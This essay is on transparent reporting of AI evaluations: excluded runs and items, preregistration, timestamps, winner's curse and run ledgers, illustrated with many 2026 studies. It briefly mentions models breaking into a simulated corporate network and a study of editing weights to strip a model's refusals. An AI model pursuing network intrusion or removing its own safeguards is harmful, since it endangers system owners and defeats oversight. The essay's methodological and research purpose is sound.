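Reports can also exclude runs with an adjective that is easy to miss, such as "completed". In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that both models had broken into a simulated company network in "every completed run". The models had no safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. To interpret "every completed run", a reader needs to know how many runs began, how many did not finish, and why.

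Suppose that ten runs began and seven finished, all successfully. If a power cut ended the other three, the success rate is 7 of 7. If the model used up its budget in those three without breaking in, the rate is 7 of 10. The difference hardly matters for a claim that the models can break into this network under these conditions, because one success is enough, but it matters a great deal for a claim that they do so reliably.

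### Different subsets under the same name

Whole items can go missing as well. SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of AI coding, has 500 problems taken from real software projects. The model must fix a reported fault, and hidden tests check the result. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the research group leaves out 16 problems that don't run reliably on its machines, for example because their tests need internet access. Model developers have done the same with different subsets:

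| Results | Problems used | Largest possible effect of the missing ones |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 477 of 500 | 4.6 points |
| Epoch AI's own tests | 484 of 500 | 3.2 points |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 489 of 500 | 2.2 points |
| Later Anthropic releases | 500 of 500 | none |

The last column gives the width of the worst-case range. A score of 75% on 477 problems could correspond to a score from 72% to 76% on all 500. That range was meaningful on this benchmark, where the best score had risen by only six points in half a year, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

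The real effect was probably much smaller. Epoch AI calculated that leaving out its 16 problems would have moved GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. At least one run on an earlier version of that leaderboard had solved 11 of the 16, so the missing problems weren't all impossible. Epoch AI also excluded the same problems for every model, on technical grounds, which keeps comparisons within its own tests fair. Exclusions do make it harder to compare scores from different laboratories. Anthropic later removed this difficulty by fixing the problems and running all 500.

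### Why checking only failures raises the score

Some items are faulty. The answer key may be wrong, or the question may have two defensible answers. Evaluators usually discover this by looking at failures, which introduces a bias because rechecking a failed item can raise the score but can't lower it. If the item still counts as a failure after the check, the score doesn't change. If the checker drops the item, the denominator shrinks, and if the checker accepts the answer, the number of successes grows.

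Suppose the team's model gives 28 good answers and 12 bad ones, and the scorer misjudges one answer in ten in each direction. The expected score is 26.4 of 40 (66%). If the team checks only the failures and corrects the mistakes, the expected score rises to 29.2 (73%), because the bad answers that the scorer accepted still count as successes. The team would have to check all 40 answers to get the true score of 70%. A safety team that hopes for a low score may instead check only the successes, which can only lower the score.

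OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). The most common flaw was a test that required specific implementation details, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct fixes. Other tests checked for features that were not in the problem description.

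These 82 problems are 16% of the benchmark, well above the 5% to 10% error rate that Epoch AI had estimated. The true rate could be even higher, because the audit did not cover the 362 problems that o3 usually solved. Some of those may have tests so lenient that a wrong fix passes.

OpenAI reasonably selected failures because it wanted to know whether the remaining failures reflected the models or the benchmark. The audit was enough to answer that question, but not to justify deleting the flawed problems and publishing a corrected score. Without the 82 flawed problems, a model that had scored 81% could score anywhere from 77% to 97%, depending on how many of them it had solved.

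GPT-5.2 solved 31 flawed problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently because it had seen related material in training. A team that dropped flawed problems only when its model failed them would keep these suspicious successes in the score. OpenAI published no corrected score and stopped reporting the benchmark, citing both the flawed tests and the evidence that models had seen the problems before.

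Checking reference answers only after a model fails distorts the score less when the questions require long calculations, as in the physics evaluation by Chandra and colleagues. The organisers were right to correct the reference answers that GPT-6 Astra's work had called into question, but nothing would have prompted a review if Astra had made the same mistake as the answer key. Few such cases are likely, because two independent errors in a long calculation seldom lead to the same wrong result, though a shared misconception could produce a match. On a multiple-choice test, a wrong answer can easily match a wrong key by chance.

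### Checking without seeing the results

The best protection is to check every item without seeing how the models did on it. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) studied what happens after a user talks a language model into a false answer. Its main experiments used 690 factual questions. Two of the authors independently reviewed all 690 this way, checking 12 features, such as whether the recorded answer was correct, whether it was likely to change over time, and whether a reworded version of the question meant the same thing. After they settled their disagreements, 462 questions passed, and a further quality check reduced this to 457.

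The review removed a third of the questions, far more than most teams would expect. It also showed that judging ambiguity is subjective. The reviewers agreed 99% of the time on whether the recorded answer was correct, but only 77% of the time on whether the question had a single unambiguous answer, so they disagreed about roughly 160 of the 690 questions. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was slightly below zero for ambiguity, but it is unstable when nearly all the labels are the same. Another measure was 0.74. If two careful people can disagree about ambiguity this often, a team that already knows the score can easily find six ambiguous items among its failures.

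A blind review can also change the score. In a study by Dutta and colleagues, six models accessed through online services answered both wordings of a question correctly 21 percentage points more often if the question had passed the review (95% interval, 11 to 31). Faulty questions are presumably harder to answer correctly, but the review also changed the mix of questions, rejecting 57% of those from one source and only 16% of those from another. A team that drops items should therefore report which kinds it dropped.

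A blind review also cannot undo an earlier selection. Dutta and colleagues chose 300 of the approved questions for a new run, but 62 of them came from a set they had already screened for questions that two of the models could answer. After accepting a false answer, one of those two models, Llama 3.2 3B, returned to the correct one on 21 of 57 screened questions, compared with 7 of 41 others. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the new run was not fully independent of earlier results.

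### Mechanical rules and accidental exclusions

Some inclusion criteria require no judgement. Singh compared compressed language models with their originals, using other people's published records of each model's answers. Singh counted an item only if both models had received exactly the same prompt, and excluded the whole comparison if fewer than 99% of its shared items met that criterion. Of 2,055 comparisons between two models on one task, Singh excluded 248 and published a table with the reason for each. There was no results file for 179, the two models had no items in common in 36, and the task had no right-or-wrong score in 33.

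These rules were sound, but at first the software did not follow them. When the prompts in the newest run didn't match, the protocol called for trying earlier runs, but the program stopped there, so 11 pairs of models were left out entirely. These were the pairs whose compressed version someone had later retested, which probably made popular models more likely to be left out. A second fault made the program miss valid scores in 583 comparisons.

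Singh found both faults by rebuilding ten comparisons from the written protocol. All 262 numbers in them matched, so the faults were in the set of comparisons rather than the arithmetic. The repair increased usable comparisons by 44%. Among models compressed by volunteers, the share with a detectable change in accuracy rose from 17.5% to 26.5%. A small team can run a simpler version of this check by confirming that the results list every planned item with either a score or a reason for its absence.

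Even a written rule can leave borderline cases, and in a small set each one matters. Singh also checked whether published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original were based on tests with enough items. Eleven claims gave enough information to judge, and one of them was based on too few items. It was unclear whether two of the other ten met the rule for inclusion. Singh kept both and reported that leaving them out would have changed the result from 1 in 11 to 1 in 9, which would have favoured the paper's argument that such claims need better evidence.

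### When removing an item makes the score better

A serious objection to this caution is that an item nobody could answer correctly doesn't measure a model's ability, and counting it as a failure blames the model for the evaluator's mistake. If four of the team's 40 items have a wrong answer key, a perfect model would score 90%. A model that got 28 right would score 70% on all 40 items but 78% on the 36 sound ones, which is its true score, so reporting 70% would mislead readers.

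An item may be left out when the fault lies in the item and someone can establish it without looking at the model's answer. A wrong unit in the answer key meets that standard, but a claim that the model's reading of the question was reasonable doesn't. The same standard has to apply to items the model passed, and a comparison has to leave out the same items for every model. If most of the faulty items come from one topic, the remaining score covers a narrower field, and the report should say so.

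It is acceptable to discover a faulty item because a model failed it, and many real faults are found this way, as in the physics evaluation. But the team should then search the whole set for the same kind of fault, including items the models answered correctly. Where possible, the team should repair the faulty item and rerun every model on it, because this preserves the mix of topics.

To check the six items it called "ambiguous", the team could ask someone who hasn't seen the results to review all 40. Suppose the reviewer flags ten items as ambiguous, including five the model failed and five it passed. The report could then read: "The model answered 28 of 40 items correctly (70%). After the run, a reviewer who had not seen the results judged ten items ambiguous. On the other 30, the model answered 23 correctly (77%)."

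## What should be fixed in advance, and how should later changes be reported?

A team can change its prompt, scoring rule or threshold after seeing the results, just as it can drop items. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), the psychologists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated thousands of experiments with no real effect to show how quickly such choices increase false positives. The simulated researcher could make four common kinds of choice about the data and analysis, and claimed a finding if any permitted analysis reached p < 0.05.

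| What the researcher may do | False positives |
|---|---|
| Choose between two related outcome measures, or average them | 9.5% |
| Add ten people per group if the first result is not significant | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
| Drop one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% |
| The first two together | 14.4% |
| The first three together | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

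Each freedom alone roughly doubles the nominal 5% rate, but with all four a false finding is more likely than not.

Simmons and his colleagues then used the same freedoms on real data. In their analysis, students who had listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than students who had heard another song (p = 0.04). The result depended on adjusting for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, p was 0.33. They had also asked many other questions, played some students a third song, and checked the results after every ten or so participants.

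*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) recounts how researchers at Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab re-analysed data until significant effects appeared. Journals retracted 18 papers, and the head of the lab resigned.

### The case for a dated plan

In 2011, Simmons and his colleagues proposed that authors list every measure and condition, and that anyone who dropped observations also report the result with them included. They later set up AsPredicted, a website for preregistration, which is a dated public record of hypotheses, methods and planned analysis, made before the data exist. Preregistration lets readers separate the test the researchers planned from the ones they thought of later, though it doesn't make a prediction more likely to be true.

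According to Vaccaro, preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. Anne Scheel and two colleagues found in 2021 that 96% of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. But in a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish whatever the result, which removes a second source of bias. The evidence for preregistration alone is weaker. A 2024 study by Olmo van den Akker and colleagues, which Vaccaro also cites, compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. It found no reduction in positive results or effect sizes, although the preregistered studies had larger samples.

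### A template for language models

Vaccaro has written a preregistration template for experiments with AI agents. The table applies its main fields to the running example.

| Field | What the template asks for | What the team might write |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, plus the access date (online service) or file hash (downloaded model) | Full version name, accessed 3 June |
| Prompts | The complete text, including system message and worked examples | Attached word for word |
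| Settings | Randomness, seeds, limits on tokens and time | Temperature 0, 4,000 tokens, ten minutes |
| Retries | How many, and when | One, only if the server failed before the model received the item |
| Exclusions | Treatment of refused, filtered and malformed answers | All count as failures |
| Scoring | For a model that marks answers, its version and prompt | A program compares each answer with the key |
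| Decision rule | Main measure, test and threshold | At least 26 of 40 right supports a true rate above 50% |
| Pilot history | Prompts and models tried, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis | Four prompts on development items; one 10-item pilot |
| Status | Which analyses are confirmatory | Total score only; scores by topic are exploratory |

"GPT-4" is too vague for the first field, because a provider can change which model a name refers to. The prompts must be verbatim because small differences in wording or formatting can change a model's behaviour.

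The pilot history is the least familiar field and probably the most useful, because without it a plan registered after a long search looks the same as one written at the start. The template also allows plans in stages if the researcher writes the rules beforehand. In Vaccaro's example, the researcher lengthens the context by 500 tokens if pilot accuracy is below 20% and switches to harder items if it is above 90%.

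Researchers who want to show that a result is robust have to list every model and prompt in advance and report all of them. The 2,430 versions of Vaccaro's anchoring simulation ranged from strong anchoring to its reverse. Without a list fixed in advance, a researcher could pick three of its nine models that happened to show human-like anchoring and report a consistent effect. There are 84 ways to choose three models from nine, and a reader who sees only the chosen three would mistake the selection for a robustness check. Researchers can avoid this by registering, say, three prompts and promising to report the lowest of the three scores.

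### When the model is already available

The template ends with a declaration that data collection has not begun. This is easy to believe in a drug trial, because the patients have not yet taken the drug. But a released language model can answer 40 questions within minutes, so the team could run the evaluation, see 28 right answers, register a threshold of 26 and run it again. The date on the plan would be genuine, and the second score would probably be close to the first.

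Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers settle their procedure on current models, register it with a list of eligible future models, and run the confirmatory test on the first eligible model released afterwards. Researchers then can't tune their prompts to the test model, because they can't query it until after they have registered the procedure.

They tried this on two tasks in which any effect had to be false. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The reviews predate widely available chatbots, so they took the true share to be zero. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The later day should have fewer calories about half the time.

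Thomas and colleagues tested 20 models with 11 configurations, which varied the prompt, the randomness settings and whether items came one at a time or in batches. They counted a false effect when a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the later day in at least 53% of pairs. The last column below, calculated from their published results, gives a baseline.

| Task | False effects on one model | Same configuration, next model: false effect again | Configurations with no false effect on one model: false effect on the next |
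|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 6 (26%) | 10% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 12 (27%) | 24% |

About 73% of the false effects therefore failed to carry over. For the diaries, a configuration that had worked on one model was hardly more likely than any other to work on the next, so the researcher had gained almost nothing by searching for it. The search was still somewhat useful for the reviews.

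Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice by registering their plan on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, appeared. Seven configurations had produced a false effect on the previous model, and six of them did not do so on Grok 4.20. The 95% Wilson interval for that proportion is wide, from 49% to 97%, because there were only seven cases.

The false effects in this experiment were mostly small. A fair coin tossed 100 times lands heads 53 or more times in 31% of tries. Thomas and colleagues set the threshold for significance at the usual 5% level at 59%, and only two of the 184 usable diary results reached it. Neither reached it again on the next model, but two cases are too few to show much about whether large manipulated effects would recur.

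The quarter that carried over was spread unevenly. In the diary task, 10 of the 12 repeated effects came from two configurations, one with worked examples in the prompt and one with a narrower choice of words. Waiting for a new model gives little protection against a bias that successive models share, so researchers would also need to vary the prompt.

A researcher who registered on a random day of the study period would have waited a median of only 10 days for a new model from any of the four providers. When Thomas and colleagues added real effects to the diary data, changing the model did not make them harder to detect. Writing the eligibility rule is harder than waiting, because a stranger must be able to use it to tell whether any new release qualifies. Researchers could also register many configurations privately and publish only the one that works. If each had a one-in-four chance of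 working, four registrations would produce at least one success 68% of the time.

The main drawback is that the method produces results about the next model. That suits researchers who use models as instruments, for example to label documents, but the team in the running example wants to know about the model it has. The team can apply the same principle by asking someone else to write the 40 items and withhold them until the plan is public. Unlike using an unreleased model, this requires trusting the item writer.

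### What a timestamp can prove

Researchers record the date of a plan in several ways, some of which prove very little. A SHA-256 hash is a 64-character string computed from a file's contents, and changing one letter of the file changes the hash. A commit is a saved version of the files in a code repository, and its date normally comes from the author's own computer.

| Record | Does it show that the plan is unchanged? | Does it show when the plan existed? |
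|---|---|---|
| Hash stored by the team | Yes, if it matches the published file | No |
| Commit in a private repository | Yes, unless the owner rewrites the history | Only on the team's word |
| Commit in a public repository | Yes, once outsiders have copies | From publication, if someone else recorded it |
| Public registry | Yes | Yes, by an independent clock |

Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, froze the plans for their first three studies in a private repository. They point out that the hashes let readers check which file they froze, but not when they froze it. For their fourth study, they used the Open Science Framework, a public registry that recorded the time.

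Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, stores the plan's hash in the plan file and has software reject any later version whose hash doesn't match its contents. This catches careless or silent edits. Someone who controls the repository could still change the plan and its hash together, but anyone who can read the full history would see the change. If the plan has a real flaw, Zhang's rule is to leave the old plan in place, issue a new version and flag the deviation.

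A team that must keep its items secret, for example to keep them out of training data, can post a hash of the file in a public registry before the run. Revealing the file later proves that it hasn't changed since the date the hash was posted.

None of these records shows how many times the team had already run the evaluation, or how many other plans it registered. If a team registers ten evaluations on separate sets of items, each with a 4% false-positive rate, and publishes only the best result, it has about a one-in-three chance of publishing a false positive, even if every timestamp is accurate. This is harder to hide on AsPredicted, which flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and on the Open Science Framework, which makes every registration public after an embargo. The remaining protection is a log of earlier runs.

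### Plans that did not survive the data

A registered threshold can turn out to be useless. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) examines what else changes when someone edits a model's weights to stop it refusing requests. Two models, each with and without the edit, made 21,600 bets on whether Polish shares would rise or fall. The first of Fafuła's three registered predictions was that the edited models would be more optimistic, and both were, by 12 and 7 percentage points.

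The second prediction was that the edited models would less often state a confidence of 0.45 or lower. Such answers made up at most 0.2% of decisions in every group. Fafuła reported the prediction as not confirmed, then raised the cut-off to 0.60 and labelled that analysis exploratory. With the new cut-off, one model's share of low-confidence answers rose from 16% to 30% after the edit, the opposite of the prediction. A small pilot would have shown that the first cut-off was too low.

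The third prediction concerned words that express doubt. The plan required Fafuła to freeze a word list before the run, but nobody created the file until afterwards, so Fafuła downgraded this claim to exploratory too. Anyone who chose the list after seeing the answers could have made doubt appear to rise or fall, because words such as "risk" and "uncertain" became rarer in both edited models while words such as "although" became more common. With a list that combined the two kinds, doubt went up in one model and down in the other.

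Fafuła also discarded and repeated one model's entire run after finding that faulty formatting had garbled the model's instructions. The decision to extend the study to more companies had relied on the discarded data, so Fafuła checked that the new data would have led to the same decision.

Xu and Chen went further over a smaller lapse in their fourth study, which examined how the mix of answers in a tuning set affects the harness that an automatic search selects. Their plan required them to save a hash of each request's text before the first call of the replication stage. They saved the hashes during the run and disclosed this as a change that affected no result. After they had seen the results, an independent review by Codex, an AI coding tool, found that under their own rules any deviation made every claim "descriptive only".

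They accepted this and reran the analysis. All 8,426 numbers stayed the same, but 5 of the 12 claims were no longer labeled as having met their criteria. Xu and Chen acknowledge that they made this decision after seeing the results. The decision went against their own interest, so readers have little reason to be suspicious of it.

The rule was too blunt. A late list of hashes could not have changed any model's answers, yet a reader now can't tell this study from one whose authors rewrote the main test. A rule that downgrades only the affected claims would preserve that distinction, but the authors would decide which claims are affected, usually after seeing the results. A good compromise is to state in the plan which deviations would affect which claims.

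In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) prepared for failure better than the others. They asked whether a model's predictions of its own behaviour contain any knowledge specific to that model, and largely found that they don't. After exploring one part of their data, they wrote down 13 expected outcomes, most with numerical limits, and the text they would publish if each one failed. Then they evaluated the remaining data once.

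Nine outcomes replicated as specified, one replicated partially and three did not replicate. In the exploratory data, one method's correlation rose by 0.22 when it received the actual test questions. In the new data, it fell by 0.01. Without the new data, the improvement would have looked like a solid finding. The nine replications should not be read as a 69% success rate, because some predictions were easy to meet. One required a correlation of at most 0.17, and the result was 0.03.

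A fixed list of tests also lets readers see how many tests were planned in total. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) confirmed the direction of an effect in 11 of 45 registered tests, and only one of the 11 exceeded the smallest effect that the plan had defined as worth caring about. Reporting 11 confirmed effects without the total or the effect sizes would have been accurate but misleading.

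A failed main prediction should be reported where readers will see it. Fukushima (2026) predicted in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* that groups of AI agents would stop settling on wrong answers once each agent read fewer than 6.4 of its 31 sources on average. The abstract states that this prediction failed in 1,414 trials, then offers an explanation based on how the claims were worded.

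### A record for every change

These cases suggest that a team should write a short entry for each change when it makes the change. The entry should give the date, the reason, the result under the old and new rules, and the new status of the claim. The team should also record exactly what it had seen by then, such as pilot scores, a few answers from the main run or the final total, because each tempts the team in a different way.

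The claim's status follows from the other parts. If nobody had seen a relevant result, the claim can stay confirmatory under the revised plan. If the team had seen results but the claim passes under both rules, its support comes from the old rule. If it passes only under the new rule, the registered prediction failed and the new result is exploratory. Sometimes the old rule yields no result, as with Fafuła's missing word list, and the prediction remains untested.

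| Change | What the team had seen | Old rule | New rule | Claim that the model beats 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider withdraws the model, so the team uses its successor | The old model's pilot score | No result | 28 of 40, passes | Confirmatory, for the successor |
| The scorer had rejected two correct answers, so the team re-marks all 40 | All results | 28 of 40, passes | 30 of 40, passes | Confirmatory |
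| The team lowers the threshold from 26 to 25 | A score of 25 | Fails | Passes | Not confirmed; exploratory under the new threshold |

The third change raises the false-positive rate from 4.0% to 7.7%, although it looks small. The real rate is even higher, because a team that lowers the threshold to 25 after scoring 25 might have lowered it to 24 after scoring 24.

"The model met the threshold of 25" is an example of bad reporting. A good description of the same result would be: "The registered threshold was 26 and the model got 25 right, so the evaluation did not confirm that the model beats 50%. On 5 June, after seeing this score, we considered a threshold of 25, which the model meets. We treat that result as exploratory."

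### Objections from language research

Emiel van Miltenburg and two colleagues proposed preregistration for language-processing research in 2021. Anders Søgaard, Daniel Hershcovich and Miryam de Lhoneux replied in 2023 with *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, written as a dialogue between a supporter and a sceptic. The sceptic worries that researchers may register hypotheses after seeing the results, favour confirmatory work and become less willing to take risks. The sceptic also worries that preregistration could encourage "flag-planting", in which people register an idea to claim it, and could increase p-hacking and publication bias.

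Vaccaro answers the first worry with the pilot history. A dishonest researcher can lie about it, but a specific false statement on a public record is riskier than silence. She answers the worry about exploration by saying that researchers can still explore and need only label the results. This is right in principle, but labels affect careers. She also wants journals and conferences to ask authors who did not preregister to justify that choice, which could easily make exploratory work look second-rate. Søgaard and his colleagues also stress that researchers must be able to reclassify a hypothesis as exploratory, as Fafuła did.

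The economist John Horton and his co-authors make a different objection to registration. When an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they write, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be", since anyone who doubts the result can run another version. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments are the easiest to search through for a good result. She compares them with meta-analyses, which also reuse existing data at little cost and for which registration is now widely accepted.

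Horton's argument is also weaker for small evaluations than for the simulated surveys he had in mind. A sceptic can rerun the team's 40 items for pennies, but a fair test of the claim needs 40 new items, which take an expert days to write. Registering the plan takes far less time, because the team already needs to choose the prompt, scoring rule and threshold before it can run the evaluation.

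## How should earlier runs, failures and corrections be disclosed?

Even with a dated plan, "28 of 40" misleads readers if the team ran the 40 items five times and describes only one run.

Five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of at least one false positive. The team's threshold of 26 out of 40 has a false-positive rate of only 4.0% per run, but a model with a true pass rate of 50% will still reach it in at least one of five runs about 19% of the time if each run uses 40 new items. Rerunning the same 40 items lowers that chance to about 14% if the model always passes a quarter of the pool the items were drawn from, always fails a quarter and passes the rest half the time.

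### How much the best run overstates the true rate

When all the runs are equally good, the best of them exceeds the true rate by about

c × s

on average, where s is the standard deviation of the score from run to run and c is the average maximum of that many draws from a standard bell curve. If each run uses new items, s is √((B + W)/n), where B is again the variance between items and W the variance between attempts at the same item. For reruns of the same items, B drops out. For the earlier example of a model with an expected score of 28, s is 7.2 percentage points with new items and 5 points with reruns.

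| Runs | c | Excess with 40 new items each time | Excess with the same 40 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 points | 3 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11 points | 8 points |

A model that averages 70% will appear to score about 76% if the team reruns its 40 items five times and publishes the best result.

How much results vary between runs depends on the model and the task. *norregel* (2026) tests whether models know dated numerical values in Norwegian law. The Gemma 4 models' answers to all 880 main items stayed in the same category across three separate runs, so picking the best run would not have improved the score. *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) asked models to solve engineering problems, some of them physically impossible. Claude Opus 5 rejected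 9 of 18 impossible disk designs in one round, but 13 of the same 18 nine days later. Yang and Wang can't rule out a change in the service between the two rounds. They published both figures, which show that the rerun moved the score by 22 percentage points.

### The winner's curse

The highest of several noisy scores is usually partly due to luck, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. It can occur even when every run is reported. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated its size for the top-ranked models on 14 public benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a random sample of a benchmark's tasks (33 at a time for a set of 50), ranked the models on that sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. They then scaled the average excess down to match the full number of tasks.

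The estimated excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. The two largest figures came from sets of 50 tasks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% |
| Tau2, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% |

An excess of 0.9 points on SWE-bench Verified is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score there in 2025. To check the method, Xu and colleagues chose the leader on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescored it on the other half. On average, the first score was too high by 2.4 points before the adjustment and off by 0.7 afterwards. The adjustment needs every competitor's results, so it can't correct for runs that nobody published.

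Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied a case closer to the team's, where someone tries many prompts on one model and reports the best. Two automatic tuning methods produced shortlists of prompts for 11 models on mathematics and law questions. The usual practice is to score every shortlisted prompt on a pool of questions and publish the highest score. Zhang and colleagues instead split the pool in half ten times, each time using one half to set each prompt's weight and the other to calculate the scores.

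The highest scores exceeded their reference values by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average. Using them to judge whether tuning had beaten the default prompt led to the wrong conclusion in 67 of 176 cases, compared with 9 for the split-half method.

This comparison favours the split-half method, because the reference values follow the same weighting rule. That rule spreads the weight almost evenly, so a prompt that scores 40% gets only about a tenth more weight than one that scores 30%. Part of the "excess" is therefore a real difference between the best prompt and an average one, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested a method that picks the single best prompt on one half of the items and scores it on the other. The usual practice gave scores 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this method did, and that gap is a better guide to how much luck added. Choosing the prompt on separate development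 items avoids the problem.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

The best-documented case of selective publication comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the best score would on average be two standard deviations above the true level.

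Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each company to a fixed number of private tests, such as three at a time. Most of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose that Cohere tested its own private versions for the study.

LMArena's operators rejected the study's conclusions and, according to The Decoder, described private testing as a legitimate way to find the version that users prefer. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they promised to state explicitly that every company may test several versions, and argued that selection bias "vanishes rapidly" because users keep voting.

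New votes reduce the effect of luck on a model's score. If a lucky score rests on 2,000 votes and the model then collects 18,000 more, only a tenth of the excess remains. But the early score is the one that gets news coverage at launch, and a 40-item evaluation never receives new votes, so its excess stays.

By April 2026, the leaderboard, now called Arena, required companies to confirm in writing that the version tested before release was the one they would release. It removes a model if the two differ. This ties the score to the released model, but to account for selection, readers also need to know how many versions the company tried.

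### When software runs the experiments

AI systems can now design experiments, run them and write the paper, which makes it easy to run many versions and report only one. In 2025, Ziming Luo, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah tested two open-source systems for four faults, including choosing results after seeing the test scores. They found several of the faults, which were much easier to detect with the full logs and code than from the paper alone. They want journals and conferences to require the logs and code for AI-generated research.

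The same reasoning applies to people. But raw logs are hard to read, so the team also needs an index to them.

### A ledger of runs

A run ledger has one row for every run. The team should open the row when the run starts, because people tend to forget the disappointing runs if they fill in the list at the end. Each row gives an identifier, the date, the purpose, the configuration, the items, the result, the status, the reason for any exclusion, and whether anyone knew the result when they excluded the run. Here is a ledger for a version of the running example in which things went wrong:

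| Run | Purpose | Configuration and items | Result | Status | Reason for exclusion | Result known at exclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, 3 June | Pilot | As planned; 10 pilot items | 7 of 10 | Complete | Plan keeps pilot out of the score | No, fixed beforehand |
| R2, 3 June | Main evaluation | As planned; 40 main items | 17 items finished, none scored | Aborted | Server failed and the harness could not resume | No |
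| R3, 4 June | Main evaluation | Limit of 1,000 tokens, not 4,000; same 40 items | 24 of 40 | Superseded | Wrong limit cut off nine answers | Yes |
| R4, 5 June | Main evaluation | As planned; same 40 items | 28 of 40 | Reported | None | Not applicable |

The last column shows readers where to look. Nobody could have dropped R2 because of its score. R3 is harder to judge because the team might never have noticed the wrong token limit if the run had scored 28. The plan proves that the limit was wrong, but R3 also missed the threshold of 26, which R4 met.

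Item-level results can help show whether the repair or chance explains the gain. The repair probably explains it if the four extra right answers in R4 are all on items whose answers were cut off in R3, while chance is likelier if they are scattered among the other 31 items. Either way, the report should give both scores: "The model got 28 of 40 right. An earlier run on the same items scored 24, but a wrong token limit had cut off nine answers. We found the fault after seeing that score."

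Not every run needs this much attention.

- Debugging runs can share a row if they used only development items. The row should give the number of prompts and settings the team tried. A debugging run that touched any of the 40 main items needs its own row.
- Each pilot needs its own row, including any that failed, with the score and the decision that followed.
- For an aborted run, the team should record how many items finished, what stopped it and whether anyone had seen scores. It should also keep the partial answers.
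- A superseded full run belongs in the report itself, beside the score that replaced it, with evidence of the fault.

Several studies already record some of this. Jhang registered the leftovers of two interrupted sessions as excluded and noted that neither had entered the data. *norregel* discloses that its author discarded one model's first run and that a second round, although preregistered, reused items whose results were already known.

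Singh, whose audit of compressed models was also missing some comparisons, goes further by recording what was known at each decision. One plan called for at least 128 rows of text with 2,048 tokens or more, but none of the 36,718 rows in the chosen dataset was that long. In the dated entry for the change, Singh states that no accuracy results existed at the time, which rules out the suspicion that the plan was changed in response to them.

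The configuration column needs more detail than most teams would expect. In Jhang's study, the command-line tool updated itself the night before the main run, and a version check then stopped the run from starting. The provider's description of the model also alternated within minutes between two forms, one listing a context window of 500,000 tokens and the other 272,000. Jhang did not test whether this affected the answers, and nobody could investigate it without a record of the version for each call.

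### Disclosures in practice

In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) studied whether a fictional identity changes the code that a model writes. An appendix describes several failed attempts they made before the published study. The first used measures too weak to detect the effect, and its plan had the same date as its data. A later one ran six models instead of the planned two, without a signed plan. They also caught a proposed dry run that would have fed the analysis invented figures matching the result they expected.

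For the final study, they wrote software that blocked the run until someone had signed the plan and the list of models matched the plan. According to their log, the AI agent running the study didn't call any models before the signature, and stopped again when a setting didn't match the plan.

Few papers disclose this much, but the appendix gives no scores for the abandoned attempts. Readers can learn why Salomon and colleagues adopted the safeguards, but they can't combine the earlier results with the later ones.

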